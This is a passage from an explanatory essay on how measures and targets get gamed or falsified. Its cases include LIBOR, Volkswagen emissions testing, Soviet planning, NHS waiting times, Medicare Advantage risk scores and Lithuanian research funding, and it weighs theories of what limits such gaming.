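The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, lacked most of these protections. It was supposed to measure the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from one another without collateral. A group of banks introduced it in 1969 to attract international borrowers, and by 1984 it was an official benchmark of the British Bankers' Association. Lenders used it to set the interest on variable-rate loans, and traders used it in derivatives such as interest-rate swaps, in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other a rate that changes with the market. By 2012, contracts worth at least $300 trillion depended on it, according to HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012).

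Each day, a panel of no more than 18 banks estimated what they would have to pay to borrow in various currencies and for various periods. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest estimates and averaged the rest. A bank could submit an estimate without having borrowed anything that day, and nobody routinely checked its estimates against actual loans.

The banks had two reasons to give false answers, the first of which was profit from derivatives. Suppose the administrator discarded the extremes and averaged the remaining eight answers. A bank that raised its answer by 0.08 percentage points, and stayed among those eight, would raise LIBOR by 0.01 points. On $10 billion of three-month contracts, that would be worth $250,000. A trader might want a high rate one day and a low one the next, so whether borrowers and investors gained or lost depended on which contracts they held.

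The other reason was reputation. The administrator published each bank's answer, and during the financial crisis a high answer could suggest that other banks considered that bank unsafe. Understating the rate made a bank look healthier. As a result, borrowers with LIBOR-linked loans paid their lenders less interest than they should have.

Barclays did both. The American derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2012), found that the bank's traders routinely asked the employees who submitted its rates to change them between at least mid-2005 and autumn 2007, and occasionally did so later. One employee replied, "always happy to help". From August 2007 to early 2009, senior managers also had the submitters report artificially low dollar rates to avoid drawing attention to the bank. The senior dollar submitter objected in writing that he would not be "posting honest prices", but complied. Barclays paid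 $360 million to American authorities and £59.5 million to the British regulator.

These answers were false, so they count here as fraud rather than gaming. The distinction was hard to enforce because each report was an opinion about a loan that might never take place. Clumsy manipulation could still leave traces. Banks of different strength reported suspiciously similar rates during the crisis, and researchers later found that LIBOR had stayed well below banks' actual borrowing costs.

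An auction bidder has to pay a winning bid, and a manipulator in a prediction market risks losing money to anyone who knows better. A company that records profits early has less to report later. A bank that misstated its borrowing rate for LIBOR faced no such automatic penalty. Outsiders who thought LIBOR was wrong couldn't correct it by trading, because it was calculated only from the panel banks' answers. They could bet on where LIBOR would be set, but the bet would pay out according to the published rate, even if that rate was false.

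Requiring real transactions would have helped, but not enough. *Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks* (Duffie and Stein, 2015) describes data covering a little under half of the market for unsecured bank borrowing. On a typical day, these data included about $1 billion of three-month loans, while about $100 trillion of swaps depended on the three-month dollar rate. On the quietest days there were only a handful of loans.

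Suppose banks borrow $1 billion at an average of 5%, and a manipulator borrows another $100 million at 5.11%. This raises the average by 0.01 percentage points and costs the manipulator $27,500 in extra interest over three months. The gain on the $10 billion of contracts is still $250,000. If the underlying market were a thousand times larger, the same change would require a loan a thousand times larger and cost $27.5 million. A benchmark is therefore safer if moving the underlying market costs more than anyone could gain from contracts linked to the benchmark.

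LIBOR nevertheless survived the scandal for years. HM Treasury's review found no noticeable decline in its use, and recommended reform because a rapid replacement could disrupt markets and cause many lawsuits. Duffie and Stein explain that traders preferred LIBOR contracts because so many others already traded them. Anyone who switched alone would find it harder to buy and sell, even if everyone would benefit from switching together. LIBOR's popularity was therefore poor evidence that it was accurate.

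Regulators eventually organised the move. In 2014 the Federal Reserve convened a group of private firms to find an alternative to dollar LIBOR. The group developed and recommended the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, or SOFR, according to regreport.info's *Group that issued alternative to LIBOR* (2023). SOFR is based on actual overnight loans secured by US government debt. *SOFR trading surged at year end* puts the average volume of these loans at $1.03 trillion a day in 2020. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had concluded in 2017 that the market underlying LIBOR was no longer active enough. The last LIBOR rates were published on 30 September 2024, according to the Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024).

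Unlike the rate it replaced, SOFR leaves out most of the risk that a bank will fail, because the loans it is based on are secured. This suits most derivatives traders, who only want to bet on or protect themselves against changes in general interest rates. SOFR is less useful to a bank whose borrowing costs rise in a crisis, because the interest the bank receives on SOFR-linked loans may not rise to match.

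### Losses that nobody in the market pays for

Each of the restraints in these markets depends on someone who would lose money from a distortion or gain by correcting it, so they give little protection to people outside the market. Suppose a city auctions a plot of land. A factory owner values it at $10 million and a warehouse owner at $8 million, but the factory's fumes would do $5 million of damage to the neighbours. The factory owner wins, and by the usual measure the auction is perfectly efficient. But the factory is worth only $5 million once the harm to the neighbours is subtracted, so the warehouse would have been the better choice. Jin and Lu's 86% guarantee doesn't protect the neighbours, because it counts only what the land is worth to the bidders.

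The same gap can appear when companies manage their earnings. If a chemical company meets its target by postponing maintenance, its owners pay for the later repairs, so they have some reason to object. They have less reason to worry about an accident that mainly harms people living nearby, unless the law makes the company pay.

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Drivers could easily notice poor acceleration or high fuel consumption and choose another car next time, but they couldn't see the nitrogen oxides, which mostly harmed other people. University researchers, rather than competition between carmakers, exposed the excess emissions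 by testing cars on the road, and regulators then made the company explain them.

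## What happens to public institutions whose targets are gamed for decades?

Unlike the researchers who exposed Volkswagen's emissions, officials who could expose gaming in public institutions often have something to lose, because their own superiors judge them by the same numbers. A Soviet provincial party secretary looked successful when local factories reported meeting their targets, so he had little reason to check whether they had.

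Some heavily gamed systems last a long time. Soviet planning lasted about 60 years. Medicare in the United States has made risk-based payments to private insurers since 1985. Lithuania was still tying research funding to journal publications in 2022, more than 15 years after it began to favour internationally indexed journals. Star ratings for English hospitals lasted only five years, but their replacement kept the emphasis on targets. Gaming was common in all four cases, and there is no good evidence that it ended any of these systems by itself. What happened to their goals varied much more.

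### Soviet managers and the plan

Soviet planners gave each factory, farm and building site an output target, or plan, usually set in rubles but by weight for food and timber. Planners wanted a supply of real goods, but they measured the share of the plan that each manager reported fulfilling. According to *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010), a factory director whose monthly output fell short by one percentage point lost a bonus of 20–50% of basic salary, and sometimes far more.

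The easiest way to meet a plan was to get an undemanding one. Planners tended to base each year's plan on the previous year's output, so a manager who greatly exceeded one plan would face a harder one next time. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) cites the economist Alec Nove's remark from 1958 that a wise director fulfils the plan by 105% but never by 125%. Managers who lied were just as careful not to claim too much. In the 16 false reports for which Harrison could find the figure, the median claim was 100.9% of the plan.

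Inventing output was fraud, unlike holding output down, which was gaming because it left the record accurate. The fraud was common enough to have its own name, *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Harrison studied it using summaries of 59 trials from 1946–47 and 88 cases that Communist Party investigators upheld between 1943 and 1962. Among cases with a recorded figure, the false output averaged 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party cases.

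These averages are a poor guide to ordinary factories, because large frauds were probably more likely to reach the files. Emigrants who had worked in the Soviet economy remembered small exaggerations as normal and large ones as rare and dangerous. Harrison reckons that for each small fraud in the files, at least a hundred others went unreported.

Some frauds only moved output from one month to another, much as a company might record profits early. In 1943 a tank factory in Cheliabinsk, in the Urals, reported on 31 August that it had met its August plan, but it did not finish the plan until 15 September. That left less output to count toward September, so it reported the September plan complete on 2 October and finished it on 15 October.

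Other frauds left people without goods. In November 1960, farms in the Ovruch district of Ukraine couldn't deliver all the potatoes in their plan. The state buying office paid them 680,000 rubles for 2,000 tons anyway, on condition that they deliver in the spring or buy the potatoes back at the retail price. By spring the farms had no potatoes to deliver, so they paid 1.4 million rubles to buy them back. On paper, the farms had met their plan and the office had bought and resold 2,000 tons at the normal margin, but the farms had lost 720,000 rubles and workers in the industrial east of Ukraine went hungry.

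The farms could do this only with the buyer's help, which was an important limit on fraud. A factory that received no steel would miss its own plan, so it would complain unless the supplier gave it a reason not to. Involving buyers and local officials made a false story more consistent, but each extra person could also betray the group. The archives contain surprisingly few cases involving medium-sized groups, and Harrison infers that those groups hid best. This evidence is indirect, since nobody can count the frauds that were never discovered.

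Punishment did less to limit fraud. The courts held 160 trials during a campaign in 1946–47 and sentenced four people to death, but the campaign soon faded. In about four-fifths of the party cases, the worst penalty was a transfer to another post, and Harrison found no relation between the size of a fraud and the penalty. Experienced managers were scarce, and when a manager lied about meeting an impossible plan, the leadership could avoid admitting its mistake.

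Large frauds were harder to hide when many regions attempted them at once. In December 1958 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev began a campaign to match American meat consumption, which required national deliveries to rise from 8 million tons to more than 20 million within a few years. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader in Riazan province, promised enormous increases, and other regions followed. Farms slaughtered much of their livestock, including horses, and officials counted the same meat more than once as it moved between provinces. One province could make up a shortfall by buying from its neighbours, but all the provinces couldn't do so at once. Shops stayed short of meat, the scandal became public in January 1961, and Larionov shot himself. Harrison argues that meeting more of the promise honestly would have been worse than lying, because Larionov would have had to slaughter still more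 animals, leaving less meat for later years.

False reports don't necessarily hide how fast an economy is growing. If every factory overstates its output by 5% every year, total output looks 5% too high, but the measured growth rate is still correct. Nove proposed in 1956 that Soviet cheating was roughly constant. If the overstatement rises from 5% to 10%, however, real growth of 3% looks like growth of nearly 8%. Harrison found three waves of fraud, in 1943–44, 1947–52 and 1957–61, so cheating was not constant. He thinks the cheating probably had little effect on estimates of long-run growth, though it may have distorted the figures for particular years.

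It is harder to tell whether the plan served its goal, because we can't compare the Soviet Union with a version of itself that had no plan. Bevan and Hood point out that under this system the country industrialised, won a world war and rebuilt its economy, but that managers neglected quality throughout. In Cheliabinsk at the end of 1960, officials accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked floors, plaster and water, and some had no roof.

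According to Bevan and Hood, some people think planning collapsed in 1991 because the authorities didn't punish gaming harshly enough. Leniency alone is an unconvincing explanation, because the authorities were already lenient in the 1950s, when the economy was growing steadily. Harrison has no comparable data after 1962, so we can't tell from his work whether fraud became worse in planning's last three decades. Decades of false figures and poor-quality goods may still have weakened the economy, but the archives he used neither establish this nor rule it out.

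### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 2000 the English government set strict new targets for the National Health Service (NHS), and from 2001 it gave each local NHS organisation, or trust, a public rating of up to three stars. Managers of badly rated trusts could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood call this regime "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet planning. One key target was a maximum wait for non-emergency hospital treatment, which was 18 months in March 2001 and was due to fall in steps to 6 months by the end of 2005.

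Gaming appeared wherever investigators looked for it:

- Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" slower times to bring them under the limit.
- Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the limit.
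- Patients who needed admission had to get a bed within 12 hours. One response was to put trolleys in hallways and count them as beds.
- Auditors who spot-checked waiting lists at 41 trusts in 2002 found deliberate misreporting at three.

Bevan and Hood describe the organisations that gamed their targets as a significant minority, from 7% to 33% depending on the study. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

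The official figures nevertheless improved sharply. By March 2003 English hospitals reported almost no patients waiting more than 12 months, while the share waiting that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine, because much of the data came from the trusts being assessed and nobody audited it systematically.

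*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compares England with Scotland to test whether England's waiting-time targets actually shortened waits. The two countries shared a health policy until 1999, and Scotland did not adopt the new regime. Instead of official waiting-list counts, the study uses the records of treated patients, which give the time from the decision to admit a patient to the admission. A hospital could improve its waiting-list figures by suspending a patient from the list, but this wouldn't change either date.

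The targets shortened the average wait by an estimated 13 days, from roughly 90. They shortened the 90th-percentile wait, which one patient in ten exceeds, by an estimated 55 days, from about 270. An earlier paper, *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007), found that the share of people on the list who had waited at least a year fell by close to 60% relative to Scotland.

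These are reductions compared with what would otherwise have happened, and much of the difference comes from Scotland getting worse. After adjustment for the trend both countries shared, the 90th percentile wait rose by 48 days in Scotland and fell by only 7 in England. The 55-day estimate therefore assumes that English waits would have lengthened as much as Scottish ones. This is plausible because waits had followed similar trends in the two countries before 1999, although England's longest waits had already begun to fall a little. Waits in Wales and Northern Ireland also worsened after 2000. The result holds after adjustment for spending, staffing and medical need. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) examines a similar natural experiment with Wales as the comparison, and Propper and colleagues report that it also found shorter waits in England.

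Hospitals shortened waits partly by doing more of what the government wanted. Non-emergency admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland, with no apparent reduction in emergency admissions or length of stay. Hospitals also gamed the waiting lists by suspending or removing patients, but Propper and colleagues found no sign that this harmed patients' health. They measured harm mainly by deaths, so they could have missed nonfatal harm to particular groups of patients, such as the blindness at the eye clinic.

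The four-hour target for emergency departments had similarly mixed results. In 2004–05, officially, 96% of patients were dealt with in time, but only 77% of patients in a survey said their visit had taken less than four hours. The survey figure had still risen from 69% two years earlier. Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best* (2018) quotes the abstract of a study which estimated that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and led doctors to admit more people for expensive inpatient care, but also reduced mortality by 14%, probably because patients waited less.

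One reason for these results may be that waiting time was part of the goal, not just a sign of it. A hospital that treats someone sooner has done some good even if its only motive is a better rating. The star ratings were much less useful as a guide to medical quality. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's rating and the quality of its adult critical care.

Bevan and Hood (2006) record in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* that the fifth and last set of ratings came out in July 2005. The government kept using targets, and the planned replacement for the ratings relied even more on trusts assessing themselves. Shorter waits had been one of the Labour Party's five pledges at the 1997 election, so ministers also gained from good figures. Bevan and Hood suggest that a cynic could see the lack of audits as deliberate, because officials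 who didn't look for gaming would not have to report it.

### Paying American insurers by diagnosis

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Members can leave the traditional version for a private plan through Medicare Advantage, and 55% of those eligible had done so in 2025. Traditional Medicare generally pays doctors for each service, while a private plan receives a fixed sum for each member. Medicare adjusts this sum by a *risk score*, calculated largely from the member's recorded diagnoses. The adjustment is meant to pay insurers more for people who will probably need more care, so that insurers have no reason to avoid sick people.

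Suppose Medicare pays a private plan $12,000 a year for a member with a risk score of 1. If the plan records another diagnosis that raises the score to 1.1, it receives $13,200, whether or not the member gets more treatment. A doctor in traditional Medicare usually earns nothing extra by recording the same condition and may leave it out. Private plans therefore record more diagnoses for similar people. Some of these diagnoses are fraudulent, but many are accurate. Even accurate ones can lead to overpayment, because Medicare uses the less complete records of traditional patients to calculate how much each diagnosis should add.

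Higher scores could also mean that private plans have sicker members. The economists Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton separated the two explanations by looking at the average risk score of everyone on Medicare in a county, including people in both private plans and traditional Medicare. When people switch to private plans, the average health of the county doesn't change, so a rise in its average score probably comes from heavier recording of diagnoses. In *Upcoding* (2020), they estimated that private plans raised scores by 6–16% above what the same people would have had in traditional Medicare.

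Medicare corrects for part of this. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payments, estimates in its annual report *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that scores in private plans will be about 10% too high in 2026. The government will cut every score by 5.9%, the minimum the law requires. A score that should be 1 therefore starts at 1.10 and ends at about 1.04. MedPAC estimates that the remaining 4% will cost $22 billion. The government could make a larger cut but has never done so.

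A uniform cut also treats insurers unequally. A plan that inflates its scores by only 3% ends up with scores about 3% too low, while one that inflates them by 20% still has scores 13% too high. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans that recorded too few extra diagnoses to offset the cut, while eight insurers had scores more than 20% above the traditional level. Frankel and Kartik analysed this problem of uneven gaming. Here it also affects competition, because the plans that record the most extra diagnoses can offer more benefits and attract members from other plans.

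MedPAC expects Medicare to spend $76 billion, or 14%, more on private plans in 2026 than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare. It attributes most of this, $57 billion, to *favourable selection* rather than extra recording. Favourable selection means that people who cost less than their risk scores predict are more likely to join private plans. For example, someone who rarely goes to the doctor may cost less than another person with the same diagnoses. Selection can happen without gaming, although a plan might also design its benefits to attract such people. Without selection and extra recording, private plans would cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare.

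Insurers dispute these figures. Buck's memo *MedPAC* (2026), written for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis in which leaders of the agency that runs Medicare put the difference in recording at only 1.5–2%. Becker's Payer Issues' *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* quotes an industry complaint that MedPAC ignores the value of what members receive. USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* explains that the total reflects quality bonuses and the formula for local payment rates, as well as selection and recording. Both the exact cost and the share that comes from gaming are therefore uncertain.

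There is better evidence that the corrections have had some effect. MedPAC had put the excess at 20% for 2025. It attributes the lower figure for 2026 mainly to a revised risk formula and to newer data showing slower growth in scores. It estimates that the revised formula reduced the gap in recording by 2.9 percentage points in each of the three years from 2024. Insurers stayed after the reform and adjusted their bids, and the payments that fund extra benefits reached a record average of $2,660 per member.

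The scheme has not saved the government money, but it may do better at making sick people worth insuring. In 1985 the government set payments to private plans at 95% of traditional Medicare's costs because it expected the plans to be more efficient, but in total it has never paid them less than traditional Medicare would have cost. In 2018 plans roughly broke even on the medical costs of members with kidney failure, who are among the most expensive patients. By 2023 payments for these members exceeded their medical costs by 12%, which is generous to insurers but gives them a reason to accept very sick people.

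The extra benefits also help to explain why the scheme continues. Nearly 35 million members receive lower charges or services such as dental care, and many would notice if they lost them. Taxpayers share the cost with everyone on Medicare, whose premiums are about $175 a year higher as a result. MedPAC commissioner Scott Sarran said at a meeting that the scheme creates "irresistible incentives to play the game", Healthcare Dive reported. Congress receives an estimate of the excess every March but has so far chosen to correct only part of it.

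### Lithuanian journals become international

To improve university research, Lithuania began in the mid-2000s to reward universities for publishing in international journals. In practice, these were journals listed in databases such as Web of Science, a commercial index of academic publications. From 2009, Web of Science added some journals that Lithuanian universities published. An article by a Lithuanian researcher in one of these journals could then count as international.

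Leiden Madtrics' *Insular policy feedback* describes what followed. It summarizes the researchers' own study of the period from 2005 to 2022, which used policy documents, publication data and 57 interviews. Officials responded to the domestic journals by setting stricter numerical thresholds and eventually drew up lists of suspended journals whose articles would earn no funding. Universities then began paying researchers to publish in foreign journals from the top half of the citation rankings. Researchers moved to new outlets, as each rule removed one opportunity and gave them a reason to look for another.

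The summary describes this sequence but doesn't estimate how much of the country's published research was gamed. It is also unclear what happened to quality. The later rules may have rewarded better work than the early ones, since getting into a highly ranked foreign journal is probably harder than getting into a journal run by one's own university. Counting articles can't settle the question, because researchers had learned to raise the count. An article count would also miss other problems, such as poor research methods. The researchers themselves think that Lithuanian institutions became better at responding to lists and thresholds than at improving research.

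One proposed reason the system persists is that officials who distribute public money have to justify their decisions. If a university asks why it received less than its neighbour, an official can point to article counts, which look fairer than a committee's opinion. Officials can use a measure this way even when everyone knows people game it, as long as no alternative is equally easy to defend.

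The other reason is that the people who write the rules are also subject to them. In a small country, a senior professor may publish research, lead an institute, evaluate other researchers and advise the government. Such a person hears about a new rule early and can help shape it. The researchers call this *insular policy feedback*, and they argue that changing the measures will achieve little without also changing who decides on them.

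Both explanations are plausible, but evidence from one country can't show how much each matters. Large countries also have to justify spending, whereas overlapping roles are probably more common in small ones. It would be more informative to compare countries that used similar measures but gave their researchers different amounts of power over the rules.

### What four cases can support

The amount of gaming is a poor guide to how these systems turned out, partly because it was measured differently in each case. Gaming amounted to about a quarter of the plan in the Soviet frauds that reached the files, involved 7–33% of organisations in the English studies, and made up 10% of the average risk score in American private health plans. These figures can't be ranked, but they show that a system can survive a good deal of gaming, and the English case shows that it can make progress towards its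 goal at the same time.

A more useful comparison is between the people who gained from good numbers and those who paid when the numbers were wrong.

| System | Who gained from good numbers, apart from the agents | Who paid when the numbers were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet planning | Regional party leaders | Consumers and farm workers |
| English waiting times | Ministers who had promised shorter waits | Patients whose care had no target |
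| Medicare Advantage | Members who receive extra benefits | Taxpayers and everyone who pays Medicare premiums |
| Lithuanian research | Officials who needed to justify funding | Probably researchers whose work the measures overlooked |

In each case, some of the people with influence over the measure had reasons to keep it, while the people harmed were scattered or had little say. A family in eastern Ukraine with no potatoes couldn't switch to another supplier, as customers in a market can.

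The Lithuanian researchers' point about overlapping roles fits the Soviet case well, because provincial leaders both supervised the reports and depended on them. It fits Medicare Advantage less well, because MedPAC is independent of the insurers and publishes its estimates, yet most of the excess remains. Independent measurement seems to help only if someone with the power to act on it wants to.

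England did best on its goal, and it differed from the other cases in several ways: the measure was close to something patients wanted, hospitals could improve it by treating more people, and the NHS was receiving more money. England also has the best evidence, since it is the only one of the four cases where similar places with and without the regime were compared. The Lithuanian rules may also have done some good that nobody has been able to detect.

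Four cases chosen because they were long-running and well documented can't show how often gamed systems survive. Someone who chose Hanoi's rat bounty and three similar failures would get the impression that they rarely do. Only one of the four has collapsed, and the end of the Soviet Union had too many possible causes to be good evidence about gaming. To make a fair estimate, researchers would need to list every target that some group of governments introduced in a given year, including those they quietly dropped, and record what happened to each one.

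## What holds gaming in check, and when does it fail to?

Officials who could have stopped gaming in public institutions often had little to lose by leaving it alone. John and colleagues build a general theory around a similar idea. They say agents feel pressure to game a measure when they gain or lose by it and can raise it in ways that don't serve the goal. They predict less gaming where evaluators are also under selection, so that those who rely on a badly gamed measure go bankrupt, die out or lose power. Where evaluators don't face that risk, gaming can go far and last a long time.

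### Discipline from above

John and colleagues call discipline that passes down through an organisation a *proxy cascade*. Suppose a company wants profit, so it judges its sales department by revenue, and the department judges its staff by how many phone calls they make. Staff can make more calls by hanging up early, even when a longer conversation would have led to a sale. Revenue then falls, which gives the head of sales a reason to change the measure. If the head of sales does nothing, senior managers have a reason to step in. If they also do nothing, the company may go bankrupt.

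This works only if the gaming costs the company enough. At the American bank Wells Fargo, employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. That was fraud rather than gaming, but the cascade should have stopped it too. The fraud went on for more than ten years and involved millions of accounts. Most of them affected the bank's profits too little for the market to penalize it, so journalists and public authorities had to expose the practice.

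Managers may also know less than the people they judge. Mihnea Moldoveanu, who studies management, makes this point in one of the commentaries published with the theory. In his example, a salesperson earns a commission of 10% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter, 15% on the second million and 20% on anything above that. Someone who sells $4 million evenly over a year earns $400,000, but closing every sale in one quarter raises the commission to $650,000. The company can rewrite the rule, but it hired the salesperson for knowing more about closing sales than its managers do.

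Another commentator, Bruce Burns, thinks the main question is whether the agent already wants what the evaluator wants. Doctors can use a three-question rule to decide how to treat heart attack patients, and the rule doesn't get worse with use because the doctors want the patients to live. This seems partly right, but shared aims didn't protect the English eye patients whose hospital delayed their follow-up appointments to meet a target, even though the staff presumably wanted them to keep their sight.

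Bankruptcy can remove a company with a bad measure, but it doesn't supply a better one. Jonathan Bartlett objects that the theory gives selection too much credit, since selection can only eliminate or reward measures that somebody has already devised. The cascade also protects only whatever goal is at the top. Jakob Kapeller and colleagues give the example of academic publishers, which have profit margins of 20–40%. The publishers don't pay the researchers who write and review the articles, and the public pays for much of the work. Profit may discipline a publisher's managers very well, but it is a poor measure of whether the publisher is good for science.

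### Arms races, and measures nobody can leave

When agents find a new way to raise a measure, the evaluator can demand a higher score or add another measure, which agents then learn to game too. John and colleagues call this a *proxy treadmill*. They expect it to make measures unstable, inflated and more complicated. For example, universities that no longer trust grades start asking about applicants' activities outside school. The pregnancy hormone is their main biological example.

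Signals don't always keep inflating. Keith Harris, who models animal signals, argues that whether they do depends on how fast three things change: how much receivers care about a signal, how much senders invest in it, and how efficiently they can produce more of it. A signal that is hard to produce can remain stable if it stays hard to produce and receivers quickly lose interest when it inflates. If senders keep finding easier methods, even that signal will inflate. First-price auctions show that gaming can stop escalating entirely, because bidders reach a point where bidding even less would lose too often.

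Sometimes an evaluator wants to stop its measure from inflating and can't. In 2004 Princeton University tried to curb grade inflation by asking its departments to limit A grades to 35% of undergraduate course grades. John and colleagues recount that no other university followed and that students began to rank Princeton lower. Princeton dropped the policy in 2014.

Suppose an employer interviews only applicants with an average grade of at least 3.5. A student who would have 3.6 at another university might have 3.4 at Princeton and miss the interview. The employer could adjust for Princeton's policy, but may not bother if it has applicants from two hundred universities. If every university had lowered its grades together, employers could have lowered their cut-offs and no student would have suffered. Similarly, traders stayed with LIBOR because switching alone was worse than switching together.

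Princeton is an awkward case for the theory because competition for students pushed it back towards grade inflation. Competition among evaluators reduces gaming only if the people choosing between them want a more accurate measure. Students choosing a university may reasonably prefer one that gives high grades. Teachers can have the same preference. In his commentary, David Haig describes teachers and students as colluding, because administrators judge teachers by student evaluations, and students give better evaluations in return for better grades.

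John and colleagues compare Princeton to a peahen that prefers short tails and so has sons that other peahens reject. The ecologist Peter Nonacs replies that the long tail hasn't failed in this case, because a peahen's evolutionary goal is to have many grandchildren and a long-tailed mate gives her sons that attract females. John and colleagues answer that a population on another island, where predators killed the males with the longest tails, would waste less energy and do better on average. Both can be right, because the tail is a good guide for each female even though the population would be better off without the contest. Likewise, high grades can be good for each student while universities as a group gain nothing from raising them.

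### Gaming that suits someone else

John and colleagues' third idea, *proxy appropriation*, is that a system at a higher level can make use of gaming at a lower one. Taste receptors for sweetness evolved to detect sugar, which is rich in energy. The artificial sweetener aspartame triggers them about 200 times as strongly as sugar does, so a drink can taste sweet with hardly any calories. This defeats the receptors' original purpose, but it is what a dieter wants. John and colleagues suggest that food companies may also use people's reward systems against them, by selling products that are hard to stop eating.

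This helps explain why nobody stops some kinds of gaming, but it is hard to disprove, because nearly all gaming benefits somebody. It explains more if we can name a person or group that could have stopped the gaming, and show that they knew about it and what they gained by letting it continue. The sweetener easily meets these conditions, since the dieter chose it.

The social psychologist José-Miguel Fernández-Dols doubts that a system needs a working measure to survive. He thinks a society can last for centuries on the illusion that it is achieving its goals, especially when they are abstract. Churches have lasted for thousands of years, although everyone knows that people who observe the rites aren't always holy. John and colleagues accept that measures often prop up whoever is in power, but not that this makes the goals hopeless. A measure of justice, for instance, will always be imperfect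 but can still be improved.

### Does competition destroy everything it doesn't reward?

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is much gloomier. Alexander uses the name of Moloch, a god associated with child sacrifice, for the pressure to give up things we value in order to compete. He argues that if agents compete hard enough for one thing, an agent that sacrifices something else to get more of it will beat those that don't. The others must make the same sacrifice or disappear. Eventually, only what the competition rewards is left, even if nobody wanted this.

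The blog Nintil discusses one of Alexander's examples, in which a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's pollution costs every farm $1, so none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farms use filters, each earns $700. A farmer who then removes the filter saves $300, loses $1 to the added pollution, and earns $999 while the rest earn $699. The others follow, and soon the lake is as dirty as before. A fine of more than $299 a month for operating without a filter would solve the problem if somebody imposed it.

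According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Alexander sees four possible ways out. Agents may have resources to spare. Cruelty may be inefficient, as when badly treated workers produce less. The competition may reward something people like. Or people may coordinate, as the fish farmers could by agreeing on a fine. Alexander trusts only coordination in the long run, because he expects technology and stronger competition to erode the other three.

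Mowshowitz replies that the world doesn't look like this. Alexander imagined coffee growers who discover a pesticide that raises their yields but makes unsuspecting customers ill. Mowshowitz points out that poisons don't keep turning up in coffee, that most communities get most people to do their share, and that most people caught in harsh economic conditions still have lives outside work. The sequel, *Perfect Competition*, argues that perfect competition destroys everything of value that it doesn't reward, so competition must be imperfect because things of value remain.

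This is a good reason to doubt that everything must get worse, but it doesn't explain why any particular thing survived. The usual explanation is *slack*, which is whatever an agent has beyond what it needs to keep up with its competitors. Slack explains survival only if we can find it separately, for example in profit margins or spare staff time, and show that gaming increased when it ran out. If our only evidence of slack is that something valuable survived, then saying that slack saved it just repeats that it survived.

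The effect of slack also depends on who has it. An agent with money and time to spare can get by without gaming, but an evaluator with plenty to spare can keep going even when it is fooled. John and colleagues say in their reply to the commentators that wasteful contests can persist when selection at the higher level is slack. Slack can therefore explain both why there is little gaming and why there is a lot. Having slack also doesn't ensure that agents use it well. Academic publishers with margins of 20–40%, for example, could afford to charge universities less.

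*Perfect Competition* offers one mechanism that does more than restate the facts. When people have nothing to spare, they stop maintaining roads, raising children and enforcing norms, so the next shock brings the system down and something else replaces it. If so, the systems with the least slack should be the most likely to collapse in a crisis, which researchers could check. The essay also warns that powerful people may prevent the collapse and keep a bad system going. It concedes that the argument might not hold in a distant future where technology has stopped changing and shocks are rare.

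Nintil mainly objects that Alexander assumes people are more selfish than they are. People who deal with each other repeatedly often cooperate, and they care about their families and follow norms that simple models leave out. These restraints help more in a village than on a lake with a thousand farms, where it may be hard to find out who has removed a filter. Cooperation can also help people game a measure. The potato farms in Soviet Ukraine could fake their deliveries only because the state buying office cooperated.

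### Selection among groups

Another reply to Alexander is that groups compete as well as individuals. A group full of people who game its rules may lose to one whose members work for the common good. Suppose two organisations have 100 members each. The first has 80 honest members and 20 who game the rules, and the second has the reverse. The first organisation grows and the second shrinks, even though the members who game do 20% better than the honest ones within each.

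| | Honest members before | Honest members after | Members who game before | Members who game after | Honest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First organisation | 80 | 120 | 20 | 36 | 80% → 77% |
| Second organisation | 20 | 10 | 80 | 48 | 20% → 17% |
| Both together | 100 | 130 | 100 | 84 | 50% → 61% |

Honesty declines within both organisations but becomes more common overall, because the more honest organisation grows much faster. This can't continue forever unless new organisations keep forming, since gaming is still spreading inside both. Selection among groups therefore works best when groups differ a lot, bad ones fail quickly, and people who game can't easily move to a good one. Small companies may come close to meeting these conditions, but tax offices and health ministries don't, because a country normally has only one of each and doesn't let it go bankrupt.

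In *Systems Get Gamed*, the economist Arnold Kling puts more weight on change within an institution. He argues that people gradually learn to exploit the rules of any business, religion or political system. The institution survives if it changes its incentives to deter the worst gaming, and otherwise it rots. Kling noticed that managers at the American mortgage company Freddie Mac kept changing their bonus schemes, and he came to see this as necessary. He compares keeping the same scheme to always playing rock in rock, paper, scissors.

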